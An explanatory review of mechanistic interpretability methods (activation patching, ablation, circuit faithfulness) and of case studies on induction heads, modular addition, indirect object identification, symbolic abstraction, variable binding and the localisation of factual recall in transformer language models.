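# Symbol-manipulation and fact-recall tasks as test cases for the internal mechanisms of language models

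## The tasks and the methods used to study them

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training adjusts the model's millions or billions of parameters until it predicts a large body of text well. Nobody writes the steps that lead a trained model from a prompt to a prediction, and the parameters are only numbers. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work out the model's mechanisms, which are the internal steps by which it turns a given kind of input into its output.

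Much of this research uses tasks that a child could do. To study how a model keeps track of people, for example, a researcher might start with "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary", and thousands of other sentences with the same pattern. Such a task is synthetic, meaning that the researcher writes the rule that generates the inputs and so knows the correct answer and the variables that determine it. Researchers disagree about whether results on such sentences carry over to anything else. Following that disagreement requires some familiarity with the models, the tasks and the few experiments that most studies rely on.

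### Inside a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe what happens there as a series of additions. Each component reads from the running vectors, computes something and adds its output to the vector at a token position. Researchers call the running vector at each position the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, one layer does this:

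vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

By the last layer, the vector at each position is the sum of the starting vector and everything the model's components have added to it. Researchers can therefore analyze the model piece by piece, by examining what a single term contributes to the sum.

The terms come from two kinds of component. An attention head copies information from some token positions to others. It assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one, then writes a weighted mixture of what those positions hold into the stream. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe these roles as tendencies: attention mostly moves and combines information, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts. Much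 of the field's work has used GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. It has twelve layers with twelve attention heads in each, 144 heads in all.

A final matrix converts the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability, so a single logit means little on its own. Researchers therefore use the logit difference, which is the correct token's logit minus that of a chosen wrong token. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the Mary-and-John task and measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small. In a sentence with that difference, the model gives the right name about 35 times the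 probability of the wrong one, since e^3.56 is about 35.

### Two families of task

The examples below are simplified, but each stands for a task that researchers have used.

| Task | Prompt | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated sequence | K 4 R 9 T K 4 R | 9 |
| Key-value recall | a 4, c 9, f 1, c | 9 |
| Indirect object identification | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary |
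| ABA pattern | ga ti ga, lo mu lo, fe do | fe |
| ABB pattern | ga ti ti, lo mu mu, fe do | do |
| Entity binding | The coin is in box F, the map is in box B. Box F contains the | coin |
| Modular addition | 70 + 60 (mod 113) = | 17 |
| Bracket matching | ( [ { } ] | ) |
| Fact completion | The Eiffel Tower is in | Paris |
| Fact completion | The capital of France is | Paris |

Every row down to bracket matching is a symbol task, solved by manipulating the items in the prompt according to a rule, regardless of what the items mean. In the Mary-and-John task, for example, replacing Mary with Susan changes the answer to Susan. This task is called indirect object identification (IOI) because Mary is the indirect object of the second clause. Entity binding means keeping track of which item belongs with which. Researchers usually use repeated sequences to study induction heads, which are attention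 heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, here 113.

A fact-completion task names a subject (the Eiffel Tower) and a relation (is located in). The model must supply the object (Paris) from what it learned in training, because the prompt does not determine it. Researchers therefore cannot invent new facts and expect the model to complete them, which limits the prompts they can use. For *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) generated 40,000 indirect object identification (IOI) sentences by filling in templates. By contrast, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, assembled 145 matched pairs of fact prompts. GPT-2 XL, a larger version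 of GPT-2 small, averaged 49.0% accuracy on the set.

Ordinary addition could involve either symbol manipulation or fact recall. The answer to "10 + 50 =" follows from a rule, but a model trained on web text has probably seen that sum and could recall 60 as it recalls that Paris is the capital of France. A correct answer therefore does not show whether the model applied the rule or recalled the sum.

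### Training a small model, or prompting a large one

One way to rule out memorized answers is to control the training data. A researcher can train a small transformer from scratch only on addition modulo 113, using some of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and holding back the rest. If the model then gets a held-back sum right, it cannot be repeating an answer from its training data. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, has described work on such algorithmic tasks as interpretability "on easy mode" because the model is tiny, it has only one thing to learn, and the researcher knows the ground truth about the data. However, the model has not been trained on English text, so whatever the researcher finds in it may have no counterpart in a model that has.

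The alternative is to take a model already trained on ordinary text and prompt it with the task, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-2 small, which had not been trained specifically to do IOI. The researcher then knows much less, because she knows the rule that generated the prompts but has to find out by experiment whether the model follows the same rule. The model must also be able to do the task. In tests by Mueller and colleagues, GPT-2 small completed 92% of IOI sentences correctly but none of the additions, so those prompts could not be used to study how it adds. Llama-3.1 8B, a much larger model from Meta, completed 71% of the IOI sentences and 96% of the additions correctly.

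### Why the prompts are so artificial

Researchers can use the rule behind the prompts to work out what to look for inside the model. The answer to an IOI sentence depends on which name occurs twice, so the model should represent that repetition somewhere between input and output. Wang and colleagues built their sentences from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The training data may include many sentences about Mary and John, but the random combinations leave little that the model could have memorised.

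Single-token names simplify the analysis because a model produces one token per pass through the network. A two-token answer takes two passes, each with its own computation. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for finding circuits explain how a model produces one specific token, and that behaviour spread over many tokens remains hard to analyse. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), another study of GPT-2 small, gives three reasons for choosing IOI: the answer is one token, the templates are controlled, and the model gets some prompts wrong.

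A one-token answer is easy to score, but there is more than one way to score it. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, yet gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. Mueller and colleagues let the model produce its most probable token and got 92%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7%. The prompts also differed, so the scoring may not account for the whole spread. Still, the logit difference measures only which of two names the model favours, not whether it would produce a name at all. This is an advantage for someone studying how the model chooses between the names.

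The templates are mainly useful for creating a contrast prompt, a second prompt that differs from the first in one controlled respect. If two sentences have the same length and grammar and differ only in one name, any difference between the model's internal states must come from that name.

### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

Activation patching means replacing an internal activation with its value from another prompt and measuring the change in the output. It takes three runs. In this example, the original, or clean, prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". The contrasting prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes the right answer "John". Zhang and Nanda made their IOI pairs this way. In every run, the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The scores here are invented.

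1. Run the clean prompt and store the output of every attention head. The score is +3.0, in favour of Mary.
2. Run the contrast prompt. The score is −3.0, in favour of John.
3. Run the contrast prompt again, but when the computation reaches one chosen head, overwrite that head's output with the stored one from the clean run. Let all later components compute as usual. The score comes out at −1.5.

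To express the effect on a standard scale, Zhang and Nanda divide the change that the patch caused by the whole gap between the clean and contrast runs:

(−1.5 − (−3.0)) / (3.0 − (−3.0)) = 1.5 / 6.0 = 0.25

A value of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means this head's output alone restored the full preference for Mary. The researcher then repeats the third run for each of the 144 heads and averages over many pairs. Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts and counted a head as detected when its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean effect. The procedure for facts is the same, with "The Eiffel Tower is in" as the clean prompt, "The Colosseum is in" as the contrast, and the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome" as the score.

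Patching can detect only what differs between the two prompts. Both IOI sentences above mention a store, need a name at the end, and contain a name that occurs twice. A head whose output is the same for both gets an effect of zero, even if the model would do badly without it. Mueller and colleagues therefore write that the contrast prompt largely defines the task. For example, replacing one of the names with a random third name makes the experiment about choosing the right person over a stranger.

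What a patch tests also depends on its direction. Copying clean activations into the contrast run, as above, tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying contrast activations into the clean run tests whether the component is necessary to maintain it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) illustrates the difference with a neuron that responds only when "Nobel" and "Peace" are both present. Corrupting either word's representation in the clean run removes the response, so both appear necessary. Restoring only one in the corrupted run does not bring the response back, so neither appears sufficient. When two components do the same job in parallel, restoring either one is enough to recover the behaviour, and removing only one has no visible effect.

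### Ablation

Ablation means removing a component's contribution while the model runs on the clean prompt. A head's output is a term in a sum, so the obvious way to remove it is to set it to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results and suggested that this was because zero is an arbitrary value. If a head normally adds roughly the same vector whatever the sentence, later components may depend on that constant, and zeroing the head removes it along with the information about the particular sentence.

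Wang and colleagues instead replaced each output with its average over a set of prompts. IOI sentences were unsuitable for this because they all contain a repeated name, so the average would still carry the signal that a name has occurred twice. They used sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to", and averaged only within a template so that each position kept the same grammatical role. The resulting average preserves the grammar and the expectation of a name but removes the information about which name to choose.

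A third option is to replace the component's value with the one it takes on a single contrast prompt, which is activation patching into the clean run. The choice of replacement can change the result considerably.

### Circuits and faithfulness

Patching and ablating single components produces a list of the ones that matter. Researchers usually want a circuit instead, which is a subset of the model's components and connections that they claim carries out the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual automated procedure. It scores the importance of every connection on every prompt, averages the scores over the dataset, ranks the connections, and keeps the smallest top-ranked set that preserves enough of the model's behaviour, generally 80% or more.

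"Enough of the model's behaviour" needs a measure, and the standard one is faithfulness. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, runs what is left on the task and computes

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference averaged over the prompts, C is the circuit, G is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. The denominator is the distance between a model with nothing left of its task-specific computation and the intact model; the numerator is how much of that distance the circuit covers.

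Suppose the ablation uses the contrast sentence and invented scores from the patching example. The full model has a logit difference of 3.0. With every component ablated, the model behaves as if it had received the contrast sentence, so m(∅) is −3.0 and the denominator is 6.0. Four imaginary circuits would score as follows.

| Circuit | m(C), invented | Calculation | Faithfulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
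| P | 1.8 | (1.8 + 3.0) / 6.0 | 0.8 |
| Q | 0.0 | (0.0 + 3.0) / 6.0 | 0.5 |
| R | 4.2 | (4.2 + 3.0) / 6.0 | 1.2 |
| S | −3.6 | (−3.6 + 3.0) / 6.0 | −0.1 |

Circuit Q recovers half of the model's performance by this measure, even though on average its output favors neither Mary nor John. The score therefore should not be read as a success rate.

Circuit R does better than the model it came from. This is possible because some components lower the score of the right answer. Wang and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2 small, and a circuit that omits them will score higher than the full model. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an IOI circuit with a logit difference of 3.62, against 3.55 for the whole of GPT-2. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of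 sentences whose opening words invite a misreading, reports a faithfulness of 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for another. A circuit that scores 1.2 describes the model no better than one that scores 0.8, since both differ from the full model's score by 0.2. A negative score, as for circuit S, means that the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model.

Percentages from different papers may not be comparable. Wang and colleagues, for example, did not subtract a baseline. Their IOI circuit of 26 heads came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, a shortfall of 13%, so they credited it with 87% of the model's performance. Circuit P would get 1.8 / 3.0, or 60%, by their method, but it gets 80% by the formula. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) finds that even when the formula is fixed, the score is highly sensitive to how the experimenter carries out the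 ablation.

A highly faithful circuit can also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits working in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who found only one would get a perfect faithfulness score despite missing half of the explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore also require completeness, meaning that the circuit and the model should still behave alike when the same parts are removed from both. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a simpler test, ablating the circuit and checking that the model's performance falls to the level of the fully ablated model.

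### Four views and five questions

These methods yield, at best, a circuit and a score for one set of prompts in one model, and researchers disagree about what such a result shows. Some think symbol tasks reveal algorithms that language models use in general. A related view is that fact-completion tasks reveal how models store and retrieve knowledge. Others value synthetic tasks mainly for comparing models and methods, whether or not the same mechanisms appear elsewhere. Sceptics think the findings describe little more than how a model responds to a particular set of prompts.

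Researchers disagree on five questions. Does a model solve a given task with one mechanism or several? Does a correct answer show that the model recalled a fact? How much does the result depend on the contrast prompt, the intervention and the score? Do the same mechanisms operate in large models and on ordinary text? Can researchers use a known mechanism to predict what the model will do with out-of-distribution inputs, meaning kinds of input that were absent from the training data or from the data used for the analysis?

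## The view that symbol tasks reveal algorithms language models use

When a language model continues "ga ti ga, lo mu lo, fe do" with "fe", it cannot rely on the meaning of the syllables, because they have none, and it has almost certainly never seen the sequence to repeat it from memory. The answer depends only on the pattern, in which the third item in each group repeats the first. Researchers who value symbol tasks argue that a model that completes such prompts correctly, whatever items they contain, must be carrying out the rule in some form. If so, its internal steps should form an algorithm that researchers should be able to find.

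Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, argue that because the tokens in ABA and ABB patterns are arbitrary, statistics about particular tokens don't help, so reliable success by itself strongly suggests some kind of symbol processing. They note that the psychologist Gary Marcus and colleagues used the same reasoning in a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants to argue for symbol processing in human cognition.

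The argument bears on an old dispute in cognitive science about variable binding, the ability to associate a variable with a value, as a programmer does in writing x = 5. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) describe the two sides in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* Classicists doubt that neural networks can account for the systematic processing that variable binding makes possible, and some add that a network that managed it would merely be implementing a classical symbolic system. Connectionists think a network can learn such behaviour without built-in symbolic operations.

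The rule in a symbol task determines the right answers but not how to compute them. A model's success is therefore a reason to look for an algorithm, but researchers have to examine the model's internals to learn which one it uses. Generalizing from one model to others also requires what Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, call the universality hypothesis, that similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. Wang and colleagues compare their narrow task to model organisms, which biologists study to learn things that hold beyond one species.

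The view grew out of three studies from 2021 to 2023, on repeated sequences, modular addition and indirect object identification (IOI). Two studies from 2025 made explicit claims about symbols and variables.

### Induction heads

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) started with the simplest transformers they could, which had at most two layers and no MLP layers. They hoped to find simple algorithmic patterns that would also help explain larger models. The most important pattern they found was the induction head, which developed only in models with at least two attention layers.

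The reason lies in how an attention head chooses where to attend. At each position, the head multiplies the residual stream vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each available position by taking their dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The softmax function turns these products into weights that sum to 1:

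weights from position i = softmax(query at i · key at 1, ..., query at i · key at i)

The head mixes the values in these proportions, so the queries and keys determine where information comes from, and the values determine what the head copies.

In the sequence "K 4 R 9 T K 4 R", the next token should be 9. The head has to attend to the earlier 9, but only the R in front of that 9 makes it relevant. In the first layer, the key at the 9 is computed from the 9 alone and contains nothing about its neighbour. Two heads in successive layers get around this:

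1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it. At the 9, it writes the identity of R into the stream, which now holds both "this is 9" and "R came before".
2. An induction head in the second layer computes its keys from the "came before" information and its query from the current token. At the final R, the query matches the key at the 9.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the 9 to the final position and raises the logit of 9.

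To rule out ordinary word statistics as the explanation, Elhage and colleagues ran a two-layer model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right places, even though the sequence was nothing like the training data.

The researchers' evidence for how the two heads work together came mainly from the model's weights. If their account is right, attending to a token should raise that token's logit, and identical tokens should score highest when queries are compared with keys. Both are properties of matrices that map tokens to themselves, and such matrices tend to have positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored near the maximum for positive eigenvalues on both properties, though the researchers were not certain that eigenvalues were the best test. They also used ablation to check whether second-layer heads instead matter because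 they relay content that first-layer heads have already moved. Removing those relay paths made little difference to the model's predictions.

The algorithm does not depend on which token usually follows R, only on where R occurred earlier in the prompt. Induction heads were therefore an early example of what looked like a general rule inside a language model. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined them by a test that others could apply to any model. On repeated random tokens, the head must attend to the right earlier token and raise that token's logit.

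### Modular addition

An induction head copies its answer from the prompt, but a model doing modular addition usually has to compute an answer that doesn't appear there. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums modulo 113 and tested it on the rest. The model soon got every training sum right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

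The algorithm the model had learned represents numbers as positions on a circle. With a modulus of 7, the circle resembles a clock face with seven hours, and each number n sits at an angle of n × 51.4 degrees. To compute 3 + 5, the algorithm adds the angles for 3 (154.3 degrees) and 5 (257.1 degrees). The total is 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. This is correct, since 8 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7.

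The model stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it cannot simply add the angles. It uses two identities from trigonometry instead:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Here w = 2πk/P, where P is the modulus and the frequency k is the whole number of times the numbers from 0 to P wind around the circle. For 3 + 5 with P = 7 and k = 1, the embedding supplies cos(3w) = −0.90, sin(3w) = 0.43, cos(5w) = −0.22 and sin(5w) = −0.97. The attention and MLP layers combine these to get cos(8w) = 0.62 and sin(8w) = 0.78, the coordinates of 1 on the circle.

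The output matrices then give every candidate answer c a score:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The model computes it at several frequencies and adds the results. For 3 + 5 modulo 7, three frequencies give these scores.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
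| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |

Adding frequencies matters more when the modulus is large. With 113 numbers on the circle, a single frequency gives the closest wrong answers a score of 0.998, almost the same as the right answer's. Using several frequencies widens the gap, because their waves all peak together only at the right answer and largely cancel elsewhere. The model that Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

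They found these frequencies throughout the model. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, accounted for nearly all of the matrix that maps the MLP layer's activations to the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained at least 85% of the variation in the neuron's activity.

Patterns like these could still be a by-product of some other computation, so Nanda and colleagues ran ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the model's loss, its average error, much worse. Removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the MLP layer's output, the loss rose from nearly zero to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing at random among the 113 answers. These tests are unusually thorough because they show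 that the model needs the proposed algorithm and that almost nothing else in it helps.

Because they knew the algorithm, the researchers could also track how it developed. During training, they measured how well the model did using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them. The model first memorized the training sums. It then gradually built up the trigonometric algorithm between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while its error on unseen sums stayed high. Accuracy on those sums jumped only in the next phase, as weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed what the model had memorized.

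Nanda and colleagues present the study as a proof of concept and caution that larger models use more circuits for much harder tasks. Their result supports the idea that a network can learn an exact algorithm from examples, but it also shows that knowing a task's rule gives little indication of which algorithm the network will learn. Their network used trigonometry to add two numbers and keep the remainder, a method few people would think of. Networks also find other solutions to this task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites work in which different training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

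### The circuit for indirect object identification

Both of those studies used small models built for research, but Wang and colleagues looked for an algorithm in GPT-2 small, which was trained on ordinary text. They began with a procedure for completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to": find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The 26 heads in their circuit appear to carry out something close to this procedure.

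| Type of head | Number | What it does in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Previous-token | 2 | Copies information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attends to the first and signals a repetition |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attends to the token after the first and signals a repetition |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Passes the signal to the end of the sentence and steers the name movers away from "John" |
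| Name mover | 3 | Attends to "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Attends to "Mary" and lowers its logit |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Does the name movers' job if they are ablated |

The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject of the second clause, John.

Wang and colleagues assigned these roles using path patching, a method they introduced to separate a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. Ordinary activation patching mixes the two, because a change to one head spreads through all later components. They gave one head its output from a sentence with three unrelated names and held every other attention head at its original value, so the difference could travel only through the connection under study. They first found the heads that directly affected the logits, then the heads that affected those, and continued back towards the input.

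The first step led to the three name movers, which placed an average of 59% of their attention on the right name. To see whether these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the five tokens the head promoted most in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

The name movers attend to Mary rather than John because of the S-inhibition heads. These heads could transmit either the repeated name or the place where it first occurred. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues patched in the heads' outputs from altered sentences. Replacing the names with random ones while keeping the pattern of repetition reduced the logit difference from 3.55 to 2.45. Swapping Mary and John in the first clause, which changed where John first occurred but not which name was repeated, reduced it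 to −0.99, so John now had the higher logit. Location therefore matters more than the name. Wang and colleagues describe the heads as using pointers, which in programming are references to where something is stored rather than copies of it.

Tests of the whole circuit gave mixed results. Removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Each of the 26 heads made a measurable contribution in at least one test. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, the circuit and the full model behaved alike. But a search for the most damaging sets found one whose removal left a gap of 3.09 between the circuit's logit difference and the full model's, equal to 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Evidently, something outside the 26 heads could perform much of the task.

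Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find prompts that would make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name. If the model picks the right name by detecting repetition, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. They inserted a sentence that mentioned Mary again, such as "Mary had a good day", before the clause in which John gives something away. The model then ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

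"Interpretability in the Wild" concludes that a mechanistic understanding of large models is feasible, and lists what it could not explain, including the role of most MLP layers and why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. The study strengthened the view by finding induction heads again, as parts of a larger mechanism in a model trained on real text, although here they signal a repetition instead of predicting the next token. If models reuse such parts across tasks, researchers can hope to learn the parts from simple tasks.

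### Abstract variables in ABA and ABB patterns

An induction head matches particular tokens, so it cannot complete "ga ti ga, lo mu lo, fe do", where "do" has not occurred before. To answer "fe", the model has to represent "the first item in the group" separately from the syllable that fills that place. Yang and colleagues looked for such representations in Llama3-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. Given two complete examples and an incomplete third, all made from random English tokens, the model completed the third correctly 95% of the time.

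They propose that three kinds of attention head work in sequence:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the items within each example. At the third item, they attend to the matching earlier item and copy its position in the example, but not its identity. The result is a label such as A or B that is the same for "ga" and "lo".
2. Symbolic induction heads, in intermediate layers, work on the labels. At the end of the prompt, they attend to the third item of each complete example and predict that the next label will be the same.
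3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, turn the label back into a token. If the label is A, they attend to "fe", the first item in the unfinished example, and copy it.

This is hard to test because a token and its role normally change together, so if a patch changes the model's answer, the patched head might have carried either one. Yang and colleagues used two comparisons with opposite predicted results. In both, they applied the patch to the prompt "ga ti ga, lo mu lo, fe do", whose answer is "fe".

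| Comparison | Prompt that supplies the patch | Its own answer | Expected answer if the head carries a role | Expected answer if the head carries a token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role | ti ga ga, mu lo lo, do fe | fe | do | fe |
| Token | ga ti ga, lo mu lo, do fe | do | fe | do |

In the role comparison, both prompts have the answer "fe", and their examples end in the same items, "ga" and "lo", but those items have role A in one prompt and role B in the other. A head that carries only the token should therefore have no effect when patched, while a head that carries the role should push the model towards "do", the item with role B in the unfinished example. In the token comparison, the rule stays the same and only the last two tokens swap places, so patching a head that carries the token should have an effect and patching one that carries only the role should not.

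The effects appeared where the proposal predicted. Patching roles mattered in early layers at the third item of each example, and in intermediate layers at the end of the prompt. Patching tokens mattered in later layers, also at the end of the prompt. The heads' attention patterns also matched the proposal. Yang and colleagues then ablated the highest-scoring heads of each kind, one after another, and the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. As a control, they removed low-scoring heads from the same layers, but had to remove nearly all of the model's heads to get the same result. The design is strong, although the patching and ablation results each rest on only 20 prompts, and the patching used only prompts that the model had answered correctly.

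Yang and colleagues also asked whether symbolic induction heads were ordinary induction heads. They scored every head on both measures and found almost no relation (a correlation of 0.13). The symbolic induction heads largely coincided with a different group that earlier researchers had found (a correlation of 0.82). The outputs of the heads in that group, called function vectors, represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate.

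They draw the most ambitious conclusion in this group of studies. They regard the results as evidence that language models do more than approximate the statistics of their training data, and that networks can reason abstractly without innate symbol-processing mechanisms. But they also think the results partly vindicate the classicists, since the network seems to have succeeded by developing symbol processing of its own.

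The symbols are only partly abstract. Yang and colleagues compared the heads' outputs across prompts and found that outputs for the same role were the most similar, but still carried some information about the particular token. They therefore say the model implements an approximate version of the three stages. This might help explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others, even when the logical form is the same.

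Much smaller models can also learn such patterns. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that two layers are enough to learn an abstract template. The three stages may be less general. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), Li and Webb found symbol abstraction heads in transformers trained from scratch, but a different mechanism in place of the other two kinds of head.

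### Variable binding in short programs

The ABA task needs only two roles. Wu and colleagues set a task in which a model has to follow chains of variables, as in this shortened program:

```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
m = k
z = q
#z:
```

The last line is a query for the value of z, which is 8 because z refers to q, q refers to b, and b has the value 8. The real programs had 17 lines and chains of one to four steps. They also contained irrelevant chains, like the one from m to k, so that a model could not succeed just by finding a number. Wu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 450,000 such programs, and it eventually got over 99.9% of unseen programs right.

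The model reached that point in three stages. During the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and it was right about 12% of the time. Accuracy then jumped to 56% as the model adopted the shortcut of giving the number on the first line or, in some cases, the second. This worked surprisingly well because the procedure that generated the programs tended to put the start of long chains near the top. The last stage began around step 34,000, when accuracy climbed to 99% for chains of every length.

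To find out how the trained model traces a chain, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain, for example from 8 to 5, and stored the model's activations on the altered program. They then patched these activations into the model's run on the original program, one position and layer at a time. If the model answered 5, the patched activation was carrying the value. In programs that the shortcut could not solve, the value moved down the chain through successive layers, from the 8 on the first line of the chain to the "b" in "q = b" and then to the "q" in "z = q". One head took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the model reuses a general operation instead of learning a separate one for each link.

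Wu and colleagues describe the residual stream as an addressable memory. A computer keeps a variable's value separate from its name, which works as the value's address. To test whether the model does the same, the researchers identified 10 directions in the stream that predicted the variable's numerical value and 26 that predicted its name. Swapping only the value directions between two programs changed the answer as expected in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%.

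They conclude that a transformer can learn variable binding without a built-in mechanism for it, and that this is concrete evidence of how symbolic computation can arise from operations on continuous vectors. Their explanation is incomplete for the longest chains. In four-step programs, patching could not trace the value past the second link, although the model still answered correctly.

The trained model also kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the model still sent that number almost directly to the end of the program, usually without following the chain. The general mechanism overrode the shortcut only when the answer was somewhere else. Wu and colleagues see this as cumulative learning, in which a network adds a systematic method to a simpler one instead of replacing it. The shortcut also weakens the argument that only the rule can solve a task without meaning,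 because the model used the order of the lines, which was not arbitrary even though the variable names and numbers were.

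## The view that fact-completion tasks reveal how knowledge is stored and retrieved

In the variable-binding programs, the model only had to find the answer in the prompt. To continue "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", a model has to retrieve the link between the tower and the city from its parameters, somewhere between the tower's name and the prediction. Researchers who value fact-completion tasks argue that this path shows where a model stores facts and how it retrieves them.

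Attention reaches only backwards, so when the model processes "Needle", it has no access to the later words that specify which fact is needed. The prediction comes from the last position, and only attention can carry information there from the tower's name. The model might therefore look up many facts about the Space Needle at its name and later select one, or it might send the name to the end of the prompt and look up the location there.

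### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for this path in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. Their method, causal tracing, is activation patching with random noise instead of a contrast prompt. They added noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle", which lowered the probability of "Seattle". Then they restored the clean state at one token position in one layer and measured how much the probability recovered. The noise had three times the standard deviation of the model's token vectors, and other researchers have since questioned this choice of corruption.

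Over 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Meng and colleagues also found strong effects in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which they expected because the model is about to make its prediction there. The effect at the subject's last token was a discovery, and restoring only the MLP outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

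A restored state might matter because it already contains the fact, or because later layers use it to look the fact up. To distinguish these possibilities, Meng and colleagues restored states as before but held the MLP layers at that token to their outputs from the noisy run. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding attention fixed in the same way did not produce this pattern. The middle MLP layers therefore seem to add something that the lowest layers lack and the higher layers already have.

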